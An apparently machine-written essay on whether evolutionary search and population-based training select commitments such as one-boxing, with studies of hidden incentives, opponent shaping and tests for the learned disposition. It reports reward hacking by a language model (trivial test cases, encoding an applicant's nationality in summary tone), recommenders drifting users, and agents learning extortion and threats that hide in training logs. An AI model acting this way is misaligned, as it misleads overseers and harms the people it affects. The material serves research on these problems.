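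Drawing new random numbers for each generation also matters. If the whole search reuses one fixed set, candidates can adapt to the episodes in which the predictor happens to be wrong.

### Using raw scores

With raw scores, the update again depends on the size of the payoffs, which restores the usual threshold for average return. Raw scores also bring back the problems that ranking was meant to solve. In the million-dollar problem, a step size that suits differences of $1,000 would move the parameters very far after one full box. Z-scoring with a few dozen candidates, or dividing by a fixed estimate of the scale, avoids most of this while keeping the relative sizes of the scores.

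A genetic algorithm can also use raw scores, by choosing parents with probability proportional to their returns instead of keeping a fixed top fraction. In a large population, each type's share of the parents then equals its share of the total return. At α = 0.6, a population split evenly between one-boxers and two-boxers and facing the original prizes would draw 60% of its parents from the one-boxers after one episode each. This method requires that returns are never negative, and adding a constant to every return to meet that requirement weakens the selection.

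### Evolving types written by hand

Two studies model selection between agents that take their own predictability into account and agents that don't. The earlier one, *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001), treats the problem as a game between two randomly matched populations, predictors and the people they predict. A predictor can see which type of reasoner it faces and uses that to predict the person's choice.

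Albert and Heiner compare two types of reasoner in Newcomb's problem. One follows what they call the Backtracking Principle, includes its own predictability when it calculates expected utility, and takes one box. The other follows the Disconnection Principle, ignores its predictability, and takes both boxes. If predictors can identify a reasoner's type, evolution favours the backtrackers. Albert and Heiner also give a causal analysis to show that this result needs no unusual assumptions about causation.

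Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure operates, including inside a predictor's model of it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses simulations to set functional agents against causal agents in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the agent will leave the small prize behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent that sees the large box empty takes the small prize.

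The population had 3,000 agents, half functional and half causal. Each agent played 100 rounds per generation, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was 99% accurate. By Topper's formulas, functional agents average 9,910 a round and causal agents 1,100. In each generation, about 1% of the population reproduced, another 1% died, and a further 0.1% switched to a random type. Higher earners were more likely to reproduce, and lower earners were more likely to die. Functional agents quickly took over within the run's 100 generations. In another run that began with only causal agents, the population reached the same state 200 generations later.

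Topper then drew the prizes at random from 1 to 1,000,000 and the accuracy from 0.5 to 1. Functional agents quickly dominated in three of six runs of 500 generations, and the lowest accuracy in those three was 0.689. Topper's functional agents know the prizes and the accuracy and two-box whenever that pays more, in which case the two types behave identically and neither has an advantage. The other three runs are therefore not evidence that selection favoured two-boxing.

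Three out of six is about what we would expect from the payoffs. With a high prize H and a low prize L, one-boxing earns more than two-boxing when the prediction accuracy is above H/(2H − L). This is true about 61% of the time for prizes and accuracies drawn as Topper drew them.

Topper's reproduction method weights agents by their earnings, so the size of the prize matters, and playing 100 rounds removes most of the luck. A search that ranked agents on one round each would need a predictor accuracy above 0.618 to favor one-boxing in this version of the problem. The figure is lower than 0.707 because a misjudged one-boxer still collects the small prize and ties with a correctly judged two-boxer.

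The other relevant simulation is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 7, mutual defection gives each 4, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 started with equal numbers of unconditional defectors, unconditional cooperators and functional agents. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal that identifies the opponent's type with a given accuracy. Functional agents cooperate if the signal identifies the opponent as functional and the expected payoff justifies cooperating.

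With a signal that was right 90% of the time, functional agents would earn 6.8 on average in the first generation, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. When Topper varied the accuracy, cooperation was never worthwhile for functional agents at 60% or below, and they spread no faster than defectors. They began to win at about 65%. That threshold depends on the payoffs and the mix of types.

Unlike one-boxing, commitments of this kind benefit an agent only when enough others share them. When Topper started with defectors outnumbering functional agents by about nine to one, the functional agents defected too, because a partner of their own type was so unlikely. The ratio stayed the same without mutation, but with mutation functional agents slowly became common enough to start cooperating and then took over.

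Both studies support the claim that selection by payoff favours types that account for their own predictability, provided others can detect the type. They offer much weaker evidence about parameter search, because the researchers wrote the types themselves. Topper's functional agent starts with the payoff table, the predictor's accuracy and a rule for using them, and a single mutation can turn a causal agent into a complete functional one. An evolution strategy or genetic algorithm has to build the disposition from random changes to weights, and many of those changes produce policies of neither type.

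## Population-based training and incentives the inner learner ignores

In population-based training, gradient learning makes almost all the changes to the weights, and selection only decides which learners continue. The gradient learning may credit single actions and so push towards two-boxing, while selection scores whole policies and pushes towards one-boxing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides the best evidence on which push is stronger, by adding population-based training to learners that optimize only their present reward.

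### How the copying works

Each learner has its own weights and its own settings, such as a learning rate. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, it repeats four steps:

1. Train by gradient steps for an interval of one to ten million steps in the environment.
2. Average the rewards of its last ten episodes to get a score.
3. If the score is in the bottom 20% of the population, pick a learner at random from the top 20% and copy its weights and settings.
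4. After copying, multiply each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and go back to training.

The random changes affect only the settings. The learners' weights differ because each learner starts from different values and trains on different experience. But copying the weights copies the whole policy, including any disposition that the learner's own training rule gives no credit for.

The score can also measure something that the gradient steps do not optimise. In a translation experiment, gradient descent trained the learners, while selection used BLEU, a measure of translation quality that gradient methods usually can't optimise directly.

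In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) treat the two objectives as separate functions, a loss that each learner minimises and a fitness that selection maximises. They study the limit in which learning is much faster than selection. Each learner's weights then settle into a distribution that depends only on its settings, so selection can only choose between settings. Their model has no predictor, but it suggests that if all the inner learners have time to reach two-boxing between selections, there will be no one-boxers left to copy.

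### Two tests for a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when a behaviour would raise the learner's performance but the learner acts as if it would not. They built two small problems in which a learner can give something up now to make its next round easier, and the learner passes if it ignores the opportunity.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero. It has no inputs, and its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for any single round is zero for both. However, predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first number zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the first number's variance from the expected error in the next.

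In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't see.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting raises the current round's payoff by ½ and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. Multiplying the payoffs by ten and adding ten gives 5, 0, 15 and 10, the payoffs in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. Cooperating corresponds to one-boxing, and the opaque box is full if the agent cooperated in the previous round.

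The policy has one parameter, which a logistic function turns into the probability of defecting. The inner learner is REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so it gives no weight to later rewards. Learning rates start between 0.01 and 1. Population-based training then adjusts the learning rate and copies the policies. It scores each learner only by its reward in the final round of the interval.

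The inner learners often took up the hidden incentive with population-based training, but almost never without it. When they did, they predicted more than 0.5 for the second number in the supervised test and cooperated in the dilemma. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the dilemma and found that cooperation required a large enough population and short enough intervals.

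Population size matters because there must be cooperators for selection to copy. The starting parameters come from a standard normal distribution, so about 1.4% of learners begin with a cooperation rate above 90%. The chance of having at least one such learner is 13% in a population of 10, 76% in a population of 100, and nearly 100% in a population of 1,000.

### A longer horizon, or a correlation

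Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. First, the outer loop optimises over a longer time than the inner learner, so it captures the later benefit of cooperating. Second, a learner's current policy is correlated with the state its earlier policy left behind. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its present reward tends to be higher.

The horizon within an interval can't fully explain the cooperation, because cooperation also appeared when selection followed every round. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this case with five learners that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. Their example has no inner learning, and copying replaces a learner's policy but not its last move. The paper works through the first two rounds, and the later rows below apply the same copying rule.

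| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Each of the other three | Effect of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | None, since learner 1 copies another defector |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperates, 0 | Learner 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperates, 0 | None |
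| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperates, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a cooperator |

In this simplified version, selection is much better at preserving cooperation than at starting it. Defection spreads for one round, while the defectors still benefit from earlier cooperation, and then dies out. But a lone cooperator among defectors scores −1 in its first round, so selection overwrites it immediately.

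Two control experiments separate the mechanisms. In the first, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a REINFORCE outer loop that maximised the total reward over the interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round, as the horizon explanation predicts.

The second control had no outer loop. A Q-learner with a discount factor of zero took the action with the higher average past reward and explored 10% of the time. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show first, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Of all 30 runs, 10 ended with the learner mostly cooperating. Some of these learners were still cooperating after 50,000 rounds, but nobody has proved that they would continue indefinitely.

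That result depended on the initialisation. Krueger and colleagues set the initial state to "cooperated last round" and gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, with its reward of −½. Without this, the Q-learner always learned to defect. The experiment shows that correlation can sustain cooperation without a longer horizon, but it provides little evidence about how often an ordinary Q-learner would learn to cooperate.

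The Q-values help explain how cooperation persisted. In the cooperating runs, both actions had an average reward of about −0.07. Cooperating earns −1 after a defection and 0 otherwise, so about 7% of cooperations must have followed a defection. For defecting to average −0.07, about 43% of defections must have followed a cooperation. These figures imply runs of about 14 cooperations separated by about two defections, and a cooperation rate of 86%.

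In a typical cycle, the learner probably explores by defecting and earns ½, which raises the average for defecting above that for cooperating, so it defects again, earns −½, and the average falls back. Bell and colleagues' theorem still holds because it only restricts which policies a learner can converge to, and this learner keeps switching.

### Why the correlation resembles evidential reasoning

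The current move can't change the previous one, so defecting comes out ½ ahead in a causal calculation. In an evidential calculation, the current move also counts as information about the previous one.

Suppose a learner is equally likely to have a cooperation rate of 90% or 10%, and its policy hasn't changed since the last round. If it cooperates now, there is an 82% chance that it cooperated last time, so its expected reward is −0.18. If it defects now, that chance is 18%, and its expected reward is −0.32. Cooperating is therefore correlated with higher reward, as in Oesterheld's account of learners that repeat what has worked well.

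As in the tickle defence described earlier, the correlation disappears once the policy is known. REINFORCE estimates the effect of changing the action under its current policy, so it learns to defect. Selection compares learners with different policies, and the learners that cooperate more usually have a better past.

### Why short intervals helped

A shorter interval between selection steps gives the inner learner less time to undo cooperation. On average, plain REINFORCE would take about 2,700 rounds to bring a learner from 90% cooperation to 50% at a learning rate of 0.01, but only about 27 rounds at a rate of 1. Selection may therefore preserve cooperation by favouring low learning rates as well as by copying cooperative policies. Repeating the test with all learning rates fixed, so that selection copies only policies, would show how much each contributes.

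Copying weights can affect training on its own. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) gave 32 simulated robot controllers identical, fixed settings, so selection copied only their weights. This did better than training the 32 independently on two tasks, but it could also do worse, because repeated copying left the population with too little variety.

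Doulazmi and colleagues found that, when settings also changed, selecting every million steps favoured quick gains. On a walking task, population-based training led random search by 3,822 to 3,309 after 50 million steps, but trailed it by 3,870 to 7,005 after a billion. Selecting less often usually gave better final results.

This is consistent with the finding that short intervals encourage cooperation, because the benefit arrives sooner in that case. In the past-self game, the benefit of cooperating arrives one round later, so even very frequent selection can act on it. If the environment takes longer than one interval to respond, a commitment that initially lowers reward has to survive at least one selection before it brings any benefit. Choosing an interval for a predictor environment therefore requires knowing both how fast the environment responds and how fast the inner learner abandons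 the commitment.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. If N is larger than the number of rounds between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

In the dilemma, a learner that cooperates still gives up ½, but the learner that replaces it gets the benefit of 1. Since selection compares learners with each other, helping a competitor lowers the cooperator's relative score. Defecting then scores ½ higher, whatever the previous learner did. The same happens when successive candidates share a predictor's record of past behaviour.

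Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. It also stopped the Q-learners from settling into mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain why, but chance may be responsible, since overwriting two of ten learners every round can quickly fill the population with descendants of one lucky cooperator.

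Swapping learners between environments works against someone who wants to select for a commitment, because it can remove the incentive to commit. A training system could do this unintentionally by moving learners for convenience, for example to balance the load on its processors.

### The recommendation experiment

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users who like the top article become more likely to return, and seeing it increases their interest in similar articles. The recommender trains only to predict clicks, but it could also become more accurate by attracting predictable users or making existing users more predictable.

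The recommender was a small neural network. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without selection, using the same random seeds. Selection took place every ten steps, was based on accuracy, and copied only the weights.

With selection, accuracy rose faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated the mix. Krueger and colleagues built some drift into the simulation, so only the additional drift is evidence for a hidden incentive.

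Krueger and colleagues compared learners at equal accuracy, because a more accurate recommender might cause more drift just by showing people what they like. Above 60% accuracy, learners trained with selection caused more drift than the others, but at low accuracy they caused less. This supports the researchers' view that only fairly capable learners exploit the incentive, though the evidence comes from one very simple model of users. The pattern also appeared only when the mix of users started roughly even and changed faster than the users' interests.

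Here, context swapping had no significant effect on the drift when combined with selection, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. The 20 copies began with the same users but diverged, so a recommender that moved between them faced a different audience each time. In the dilemma, by contrast, the best immediate action was the same in every copy. Swapping is therefore a doubtful remedy when the environment adapts to the learner in lasting ways, as it does in many of the cases where someone would want to use it.

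### How close this is to a predictor

The past-self game has Newcomb's payoffs but no predictor that examines the policy. The next state depends only on the agent's move, so the game is an ordinary decision process with a hidden state. An agent that valued the next round's reward more than half as much as the current round's would cooperate for purely causal reasons. In a single round of Newcomb's problem, caring more about the future makes no difference, because the action has no later benefit.

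The horizon result therefore doesn't carry over to a one-round Newcomb problem, but the comparison between policies does. If a predictor examined each learner's current weights, a one-boxer's score would include the full box from the first round after copying, whereas the new cooperator in the table above has to recover in round 4 from an earlier learner's defection. Selection should then favour one-boxing more directly than it favoured cooperation, if it averages enough episodes to keep lucky two-boxers out of the top 20%. No published experiment appears to combine population-based training with such a predictor, so whether this selection would overcome the inner learner is untested.

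No 2025 or 2026 replication of Krueger and colleagues' tests appears to have been published either. The closest recent work is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which makes learners short-sighted on purpose to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. In one of the paper's tasks, a language model writes test cases for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model did not learn to do this when each step was trained only on its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the step would be.

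The protection depended on keeping later outcomes out of the training signal. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the result a frozen copy of a model got by finishing the task, the hacking returned. In a loan task, the model learned to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, which influenced the frozen model's decision.

Their experiments had no outer loop that selected among learners. Population-based training could let later outcomes influence training again if it copied the short-sighted learners whose completed tasks scored highest. The training signal for each step would be unchanged, but the weights that survived would depend on the outcome of the whole task.

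## Testing which commitments the search has selected

When a search on Newcomb's problem ends in one-boxing, the policy it found may respond to the predictor, but it may also just pick whichever option comes first, or give up $1,000 whenever it can. All three policies can earn the same amount in Newcomb's problem, so distinguishing them requires testing on other problems where they earn different amounts.

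### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver offers a lift into town for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment but is good at telling whether a promise is sincere. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, value the rescue at $1,000,000 and assume the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy.

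Once the hitchhiker is in town, he gains nothing by paying the driver. A causal reasoner therefore keeps the money, and so does an evidential one, because he already knows that the rescue has happened. Neither can sincerely promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves both behind.

Let L be the value of rescue, c the payment and q the policy's probability of paying once in town. If the driver reads q and rescues with that probability, the average return is

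q(L − cq)

The slope of the expected return with respect to q is L − 2cq, which lies between 998,000 and 1,000,000 for these amounts, so a search that scores whole policies raises q to 1. The action part of the slope is −cq, the loss from paying more often in town. The response part is L − cq, the gain from more frequent rescue. An action-level learner follows only the action part and learns to keep the money.

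The search may have worked correctly even if it settles on a payment rate below 1. With a rescue worth L = 10 and a payment of c = 8, the return peaks at q = 0.625, where it is 3.125, compared with 2 for always paying. The best rate is below 1 whenever the rescue is worth less than twice the payment and the driver knows only the probability of payment. If the driver foresees the act itself, the return is q(L − c), so always paying is best whenever L exceeds c.

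### Two kinds of blackmail

In XOR blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has termites or the homeowner would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an earlier version in which the victim is an artificial stock trader, the possible loss is $150 million and the blackmailer has access to the trader's source code.

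Suppose 1% of houses have termites and the predictor is never wrong. A refuser receives the letter only when there are termites, and loses $10,000 on average. A payer loses the same average amount to termites, plus $1,000 in the 99% of episodes where there are none and the letter arrives, for an average loss of $10,990. Whole-policy search therefore selects refusing. An evidential reasoner who has read the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites.

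Yudkowsky and Soares also describe mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish the victim's secrets, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the victim will pay. Causal and evidential reasoners both pay once the program is running, while an agent committed to refusing never receives the demand.

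The table assumes predictors that make no mistakes.

| Problem | Average returns | Best disposition | Causal choice at the time | Evidential choice at the time | Habit of giving up $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box $1,000,000, two boxes $1,000 | One box | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay $999,000, keep $0 | Pay | Keep | Keep | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse −$10,000, pay −$10,990 | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
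| Mechanical blackmail | Refuse $0, pay −$1,000 | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Pay |

A policy that one-boxes and pays the driver could still be one that simply parts with $1,000 whenever asked. The blackmail problems expose it.

### How hard the blackmail difference is to measure

In XOR blackmail, refusers earn only $990 more than payers per episode on average, while the risk of termites gives single-episode returns a standard deviation of about $99,500. By the earlier episode-count method, distinguishing refusers from payers at two standard errors takes about 80,000 independent episodes of each.

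Sharing random seeds cuts the number of episodes needed to a handful. If the same random number decides whether each type has termites, the refuser finishes exactly $1,000 ahead in 99% of paired episodes, and the two tie in the rest.

Ranking also works here because a refuser without termites scores 0, which no payer can match. Refusers therefore win about 99% of single-episode comparisons, even with independent draws. In Newcomb's problem, however, ranking can hide the large prize.

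The same ranking can also select the worse policy in mechanical blackmail. Suppose the blackmailer misjudges 1% of refusers. Refusers then lose $10,000 on average and payers lose $1,000, so paying is better. But 99% of refusers lose nothing and outrank every payer, so a search that ranks single episodes still selects refusing.

In XOR blackmail, an action-level learner learns to pay if the predictor has the agent's random seed and to refuse if it doesn't. With the seed, the predictor foresees each drawn action, so the learner's payoffs after reading the letter average −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing. Without the seed, the drawn action carries no information about termites. Whole-policy search selects refusing either way.

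### Threats

Paying the driver is a commitment that most people would welcome in an agent. A threat is a commitment too.

Suppose an agent demands a prize G and, if the target refuses, carries out a threat with probability τ at a cost K to itself. The target reads τ and gives in with that probability. The agent's average return is

τG − τ(1 − τ)K

With G = 10 and K = 5, the score rises from 0 at τ = 0 to 10 at τ = 1, so the search selects an agent that always carries out its threats. The score does not include the harm to the target.

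With K = 20, the return falls until τ reaches 0.25 and then rises to the same 10. A search that starts below 0.25 and takes small steps learns to make empty demands. A search can learn to threaten if it starts above 0.25 or if its noise scale is large enough to cross the dip.

The agent gives up some reward to keep a promise each time the promise works, but gives up reward to carry out a threat only when the threat fails. At τ = 1 the target always gives in, so the agent never does anything violent or spiteful in training, and a log of its actions would look harmless.

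Threats gain the agent nothing if the targets refuse no matter what the agent would do. The return is then −Kτ, so the search selects τ = 0. Selection among targets can produce such refusers, as in mechanical blackmail, if blackmailers notice the refusal and stop making demands. If both sides have already committed, both can lose heavily.

### Training against co-players that learn

Three studies trained agents against co-players that adapt to them by learning from repeated experience, without having to predict anything. If the agent is scored on its total return over the co-player's learning run, the score includes the effect of that adaptation.

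The studies are good evidence about which commitments a search can find, but weaker evidence about Newcomb's problem. The agent's early actions cause the co-player's later behaviour, so a causal reasoner who cared about later episodes would also try to influence that behaviour.

The studies use a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can react to earlier moves. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

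*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trained one fixed policy against participants who improved their own policies by 50 gradient steps. It used two optimisers, one that differentiated through the participants' learning and an evolution strategy with 256 candidates and a noise scale of 1. The policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

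Across 12 two-player games, both optimisers matched the best of several standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. They clearly beat the best standard strategy only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Balaguer and colleagues report no extortion, but they also do not analyse how the winning policy treated its co-player.

In a further experiment, a policy divided a shared fund among four contributors and was scored on their total welfare. The trained policy beat four standard ways of dividing the fund, both with artificial learners and with 236 groups of people. It was trained with the differentiating optimiser, so the result is not evidence about zeroth-order search. The analysis also discarded 39% of responses because people dropped out.

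In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) let the agent change its policy between episodes. Their method, M-FOS, trains a network that takes both players' current policies as input and outputs the agent's next one. They tried a genetic algorithm with 2,048 candidates and the policy-gradient method PPO. Their main results give the better of the two for each matchup, and the appendix reports them separately. One of the opponents, LOLA, computes its updates from a prediction of the other player's next gradient step.

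| M-FOS optimiser | Opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma | M-FOS score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Naive gradient learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Genetic algorithm | Naive gradient learner | −0.745 | −1.69 |
| PPO | LOLA | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| Genetic algorithm | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| PPO | Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Only the genetic algorithm learned to exploit LOLA. PPO exploited the naive learner more heavily, driving it below the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. M-FOS achieved this by playing something like tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then switching between extortion and plain defection. Part of its gain therefore came from the learner's slow updates, and a fixed commitment would not have produced that part.

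Against an opponent that calculated its best response to each new policy, M-FOS scored −0.71 with a policy close to zero-determinant extortion, a family of strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner enforces a linear relationship between the two players' scores, so that the opponent does best by cooperating but the extortioner gains more than the opponent from that cooperation. Lu and colleagues do not say which optimiser found this policy.

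Lu and colleagues got two M-FOS agents to play close to tit-for-tat by starting each against naive learners and gradually replacing those opponents with M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) similarly describes how agents trained against naive learners commonly learn to exploit them, while agents trained against each other learn to reciprocate.

In their Chicken experiments, each player can swerve or drive straight, and both get −100 if neither swerves. LOLA tended to drive straight, and this threat scored 0.94 against a naive learner. When two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −85.96 each.

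In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Lu and colleagues used only PPO in this game. M-FOS scored 44.26 and its learning partner scored −24.62. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that M-FOS guided its partner towards socially optimal cooperation, but these scores suggest that the partner did most of the cooperating. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each, or 41.12 together, more than twice the 19.64 that M-FOS and its learning partner scored together.

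*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) used an evolution strategy with populations of 1,000 to 4,000 to train its own agent, Shaper. Shaper is a single network whose memory persists across the episodes in which its co-player learns. In a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds per episode, Shaper scored −0.1 and the naive learner it played scored −2.8. M-FOS scored −0.6 to the learner's −2.3, and the Good Shepherd agent scored −1.0 to the learner's −1.3. Khan and colleagues call all three policies extortion-like, though the label fits the Good Shepherd policy only loosely.

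They also built a Prisoner's Dilemma into a larger grid, where players collect cooperate and defect coins before interacting.

| Agent and optimiser | Agent's score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper, evolution strategy | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategy | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| M-FOS, PPO | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| Two naive learners | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Here shaping helped both players. Shaper picked up most of the defect coins early, which left its co-player with cooperate coins and taught it to cooperate. M-FOS earned about twice as much reward when optimised with an evolution strategy as with PPO.

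An agent can score highly without a sophisticated commitment. In Khan and colleagues' Coin Game, Shaper scored 4.63 to its opponent's −3.35, but the memoryless Good Shepherd agent did better, with 5.44 to −4.17. The researchers found that an agent could suppress a beginner's learning just by reaching every coin first, so they changed what players observe and checked that beginners could still learn against a competent opponent.

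### Four checks, in order

The checks below measure a trained policy's choices directly, with its parameters frozen, so they need far fewer episodes than the search needed to detect differences in return.

One test is to replace the predictor with one that ignores the policy and fills the opaque box at random half the time. The policy must be able to learn about this change, either from a description or from earlier rounds it can remember. If the opaque box holds 10 when filled and the other box always holds 5, a one-boxer now averages 5 and a two-boxer 10. A policy that one-boxes because of how the predictor responds should therefore switch to two-boxing. A policy that can't learn about the change will keep one-boxing whatever its reasons, so the test is uninformative for it.

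Khan and colleagues ran a similar test in the Prisoner's Dilemma by stopping the co-player's learning after two episodes. Shaper responded by exploiting co-players frozen in a cooperative state, defecting against them. It scored −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version without memory across episodes, which did not change its behavior. Shaper's earlier cooperation evidently depended on its ability to influence the co-player.

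Neal offers two further cases for this check: the Prisoner's Dilemma between similar people and voting in a large election. Neal argues that both resemble a Newcomb problem in which the predictor relies on general statistics, so the equivalent of two-boxing is correct in each.

**2. Varying the predictor's accuracy.** This test gives the policy the predictor's accuracy as an input and measures where the policy's choice changes. The best disposition changes at a different accuracy in each problem, and with the stakes below, most of these accuracies are far apart.

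| Problem | Stakes | Accuracy at which the best disposition changes |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Prizes of 10 and 1 | One-box above 0.55 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Rescue worth 10, payment of 5 | Pay above 0.67 |
| Mechanical blackmail | Damage of 10, payment of 1 | Refuse above 0.91 |
| XOR blackmail | Any | Refuse at every accuracy |

A policy that had only learned to trust predictors above some fixed accuracy would switch at that accuracy in every row. With the original stakes, the predictor must be much more accurate in the blackmail row for refusing to be the better choice. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that refusers lose $900 on average when the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, which is still better than paying $1,000. Paying is better when that error rate is above 0.1%.

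The search's settings can shift the switching points. A policy from a search that ranked single episodes may respond to accuracy but one-box only when accuracy is above about 0.71, as calculated earlier. If the policy receives no information about accuracy, an experimenter can instead repeat the search at several accuracies, but this tests the search rather than the policy.

**3. Changing the surface story.** This test keeps the payoffs but replaces the boxes with something else, reverses the order of the options and renames them. Yudkowsky and Soares invent a rule that always picks the action whose name comes first alphabetically. When the options are labeled "one box" and "two boxes", and "pay" and "refuse", this rule one-boxes and pays the driver. It also pays both blackmailers, and renaming the options would reverse its choices.

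People don't reliably pass this check either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people would pay the driver in the hitchhiker problem but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem that Topper simulated, even though the two problems are equivalent. They suggest that this is partly because of the vivid detail in each story.

For language models, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses an existing set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, with the options shuffled. Some questions test a model's attitude, for instance what an agent should do when playing against an exact copy of itself. Others test how well it reasons about these problems, for instance whether someone about to face the transparent Newcomb problem should wear a sleep mask. Comparing the two kinds helps to distinguish a model that rejects a commitment from one that has misread the problem.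 Two random sets of answers agree on 34.1% of the questions, which gives a baseline for judging how consistent a model's answers are before and after a change. A model's answers may still differ from how it acts when a return depends on its actions.

**4. Inspecting situations that the policy no longer reaches.** The experimenter records what the policy does when it receives the blackmail letter it otherwise never gets, meets the refusal its threats have always prevented, or arrives in town despite being known not to pay. Of the four checks, only this one tests directly for a fully effective threat.

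In the transparent Newcomb problem, testing can also expose a habit. The prediction concerns only what the agent does when it sees both boxes full, so an agent that sees the large box empty loses nothing by taking the $1,000. A policy that still leaves the money has probably learned to avoid the small box in general.

The search has almost no chance of correcting this mistake through average returns. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, a one-boxer sees an empty box in 1% of episodes, so taking the $1,000 in those episodes rather than leaving it adds only $10 to its average. Detecting that difference would take about 800 million independent episodes per type.

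### Habit or decision theory

One objection is that the search teaches the policy a habit rather than a decision theory. The search rewards parameters that produce one-boxing, whether or not the policy represents the predictor, compares returns or has any reason for its choice. A network can easily acquire a fixed bias towards one output, so a habit is the more likely explanation if the search trained only on Newcomb's problem.

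Yudkowsky and Soares offer a reply, although they are defending functional decision theory, not a training method. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it, and not on how the agent reaches its choice. Newcomb's problem is fair, they argue, because the predictor rewards anyone who can be relied on to take one box, whatever the reason. The return therefore depends only on the agent's disposition, and a habitual one-boxer earns as much as an agent that has worked out the whole argument.

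This reply holds in the problem used for training if the predictor responds to behaviour and not to irrelevant features of the weights, and if the score is the money the policy actually earned.

Oesterheld's work on approval-directed agents shows why the second condition matters. The agent's own decision theory determines its choices if an overseer sees the payoff and scores the agent by it, but the overseer's theory determines them if the overseer sees only the action and estimates its worth. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential overseer would score one-boxing higher, while a causal overseer would always score two-boxing $1,000 higher. A search that relied on such estimates would select whichever disposition the overseer preferred.

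Sjölander complains that philosophers often say one decision theory outperforms another without defining performance, and proposes measuring a theory by the average utility if everyone in a population had to follow it. The whole-policy score also defines performance explicitly, as the result of letting a given θ control the agent. But it covers only the problems in the training set, and a habit and a decision theory that produce the same choices on those problems can produce different choices on a new one.

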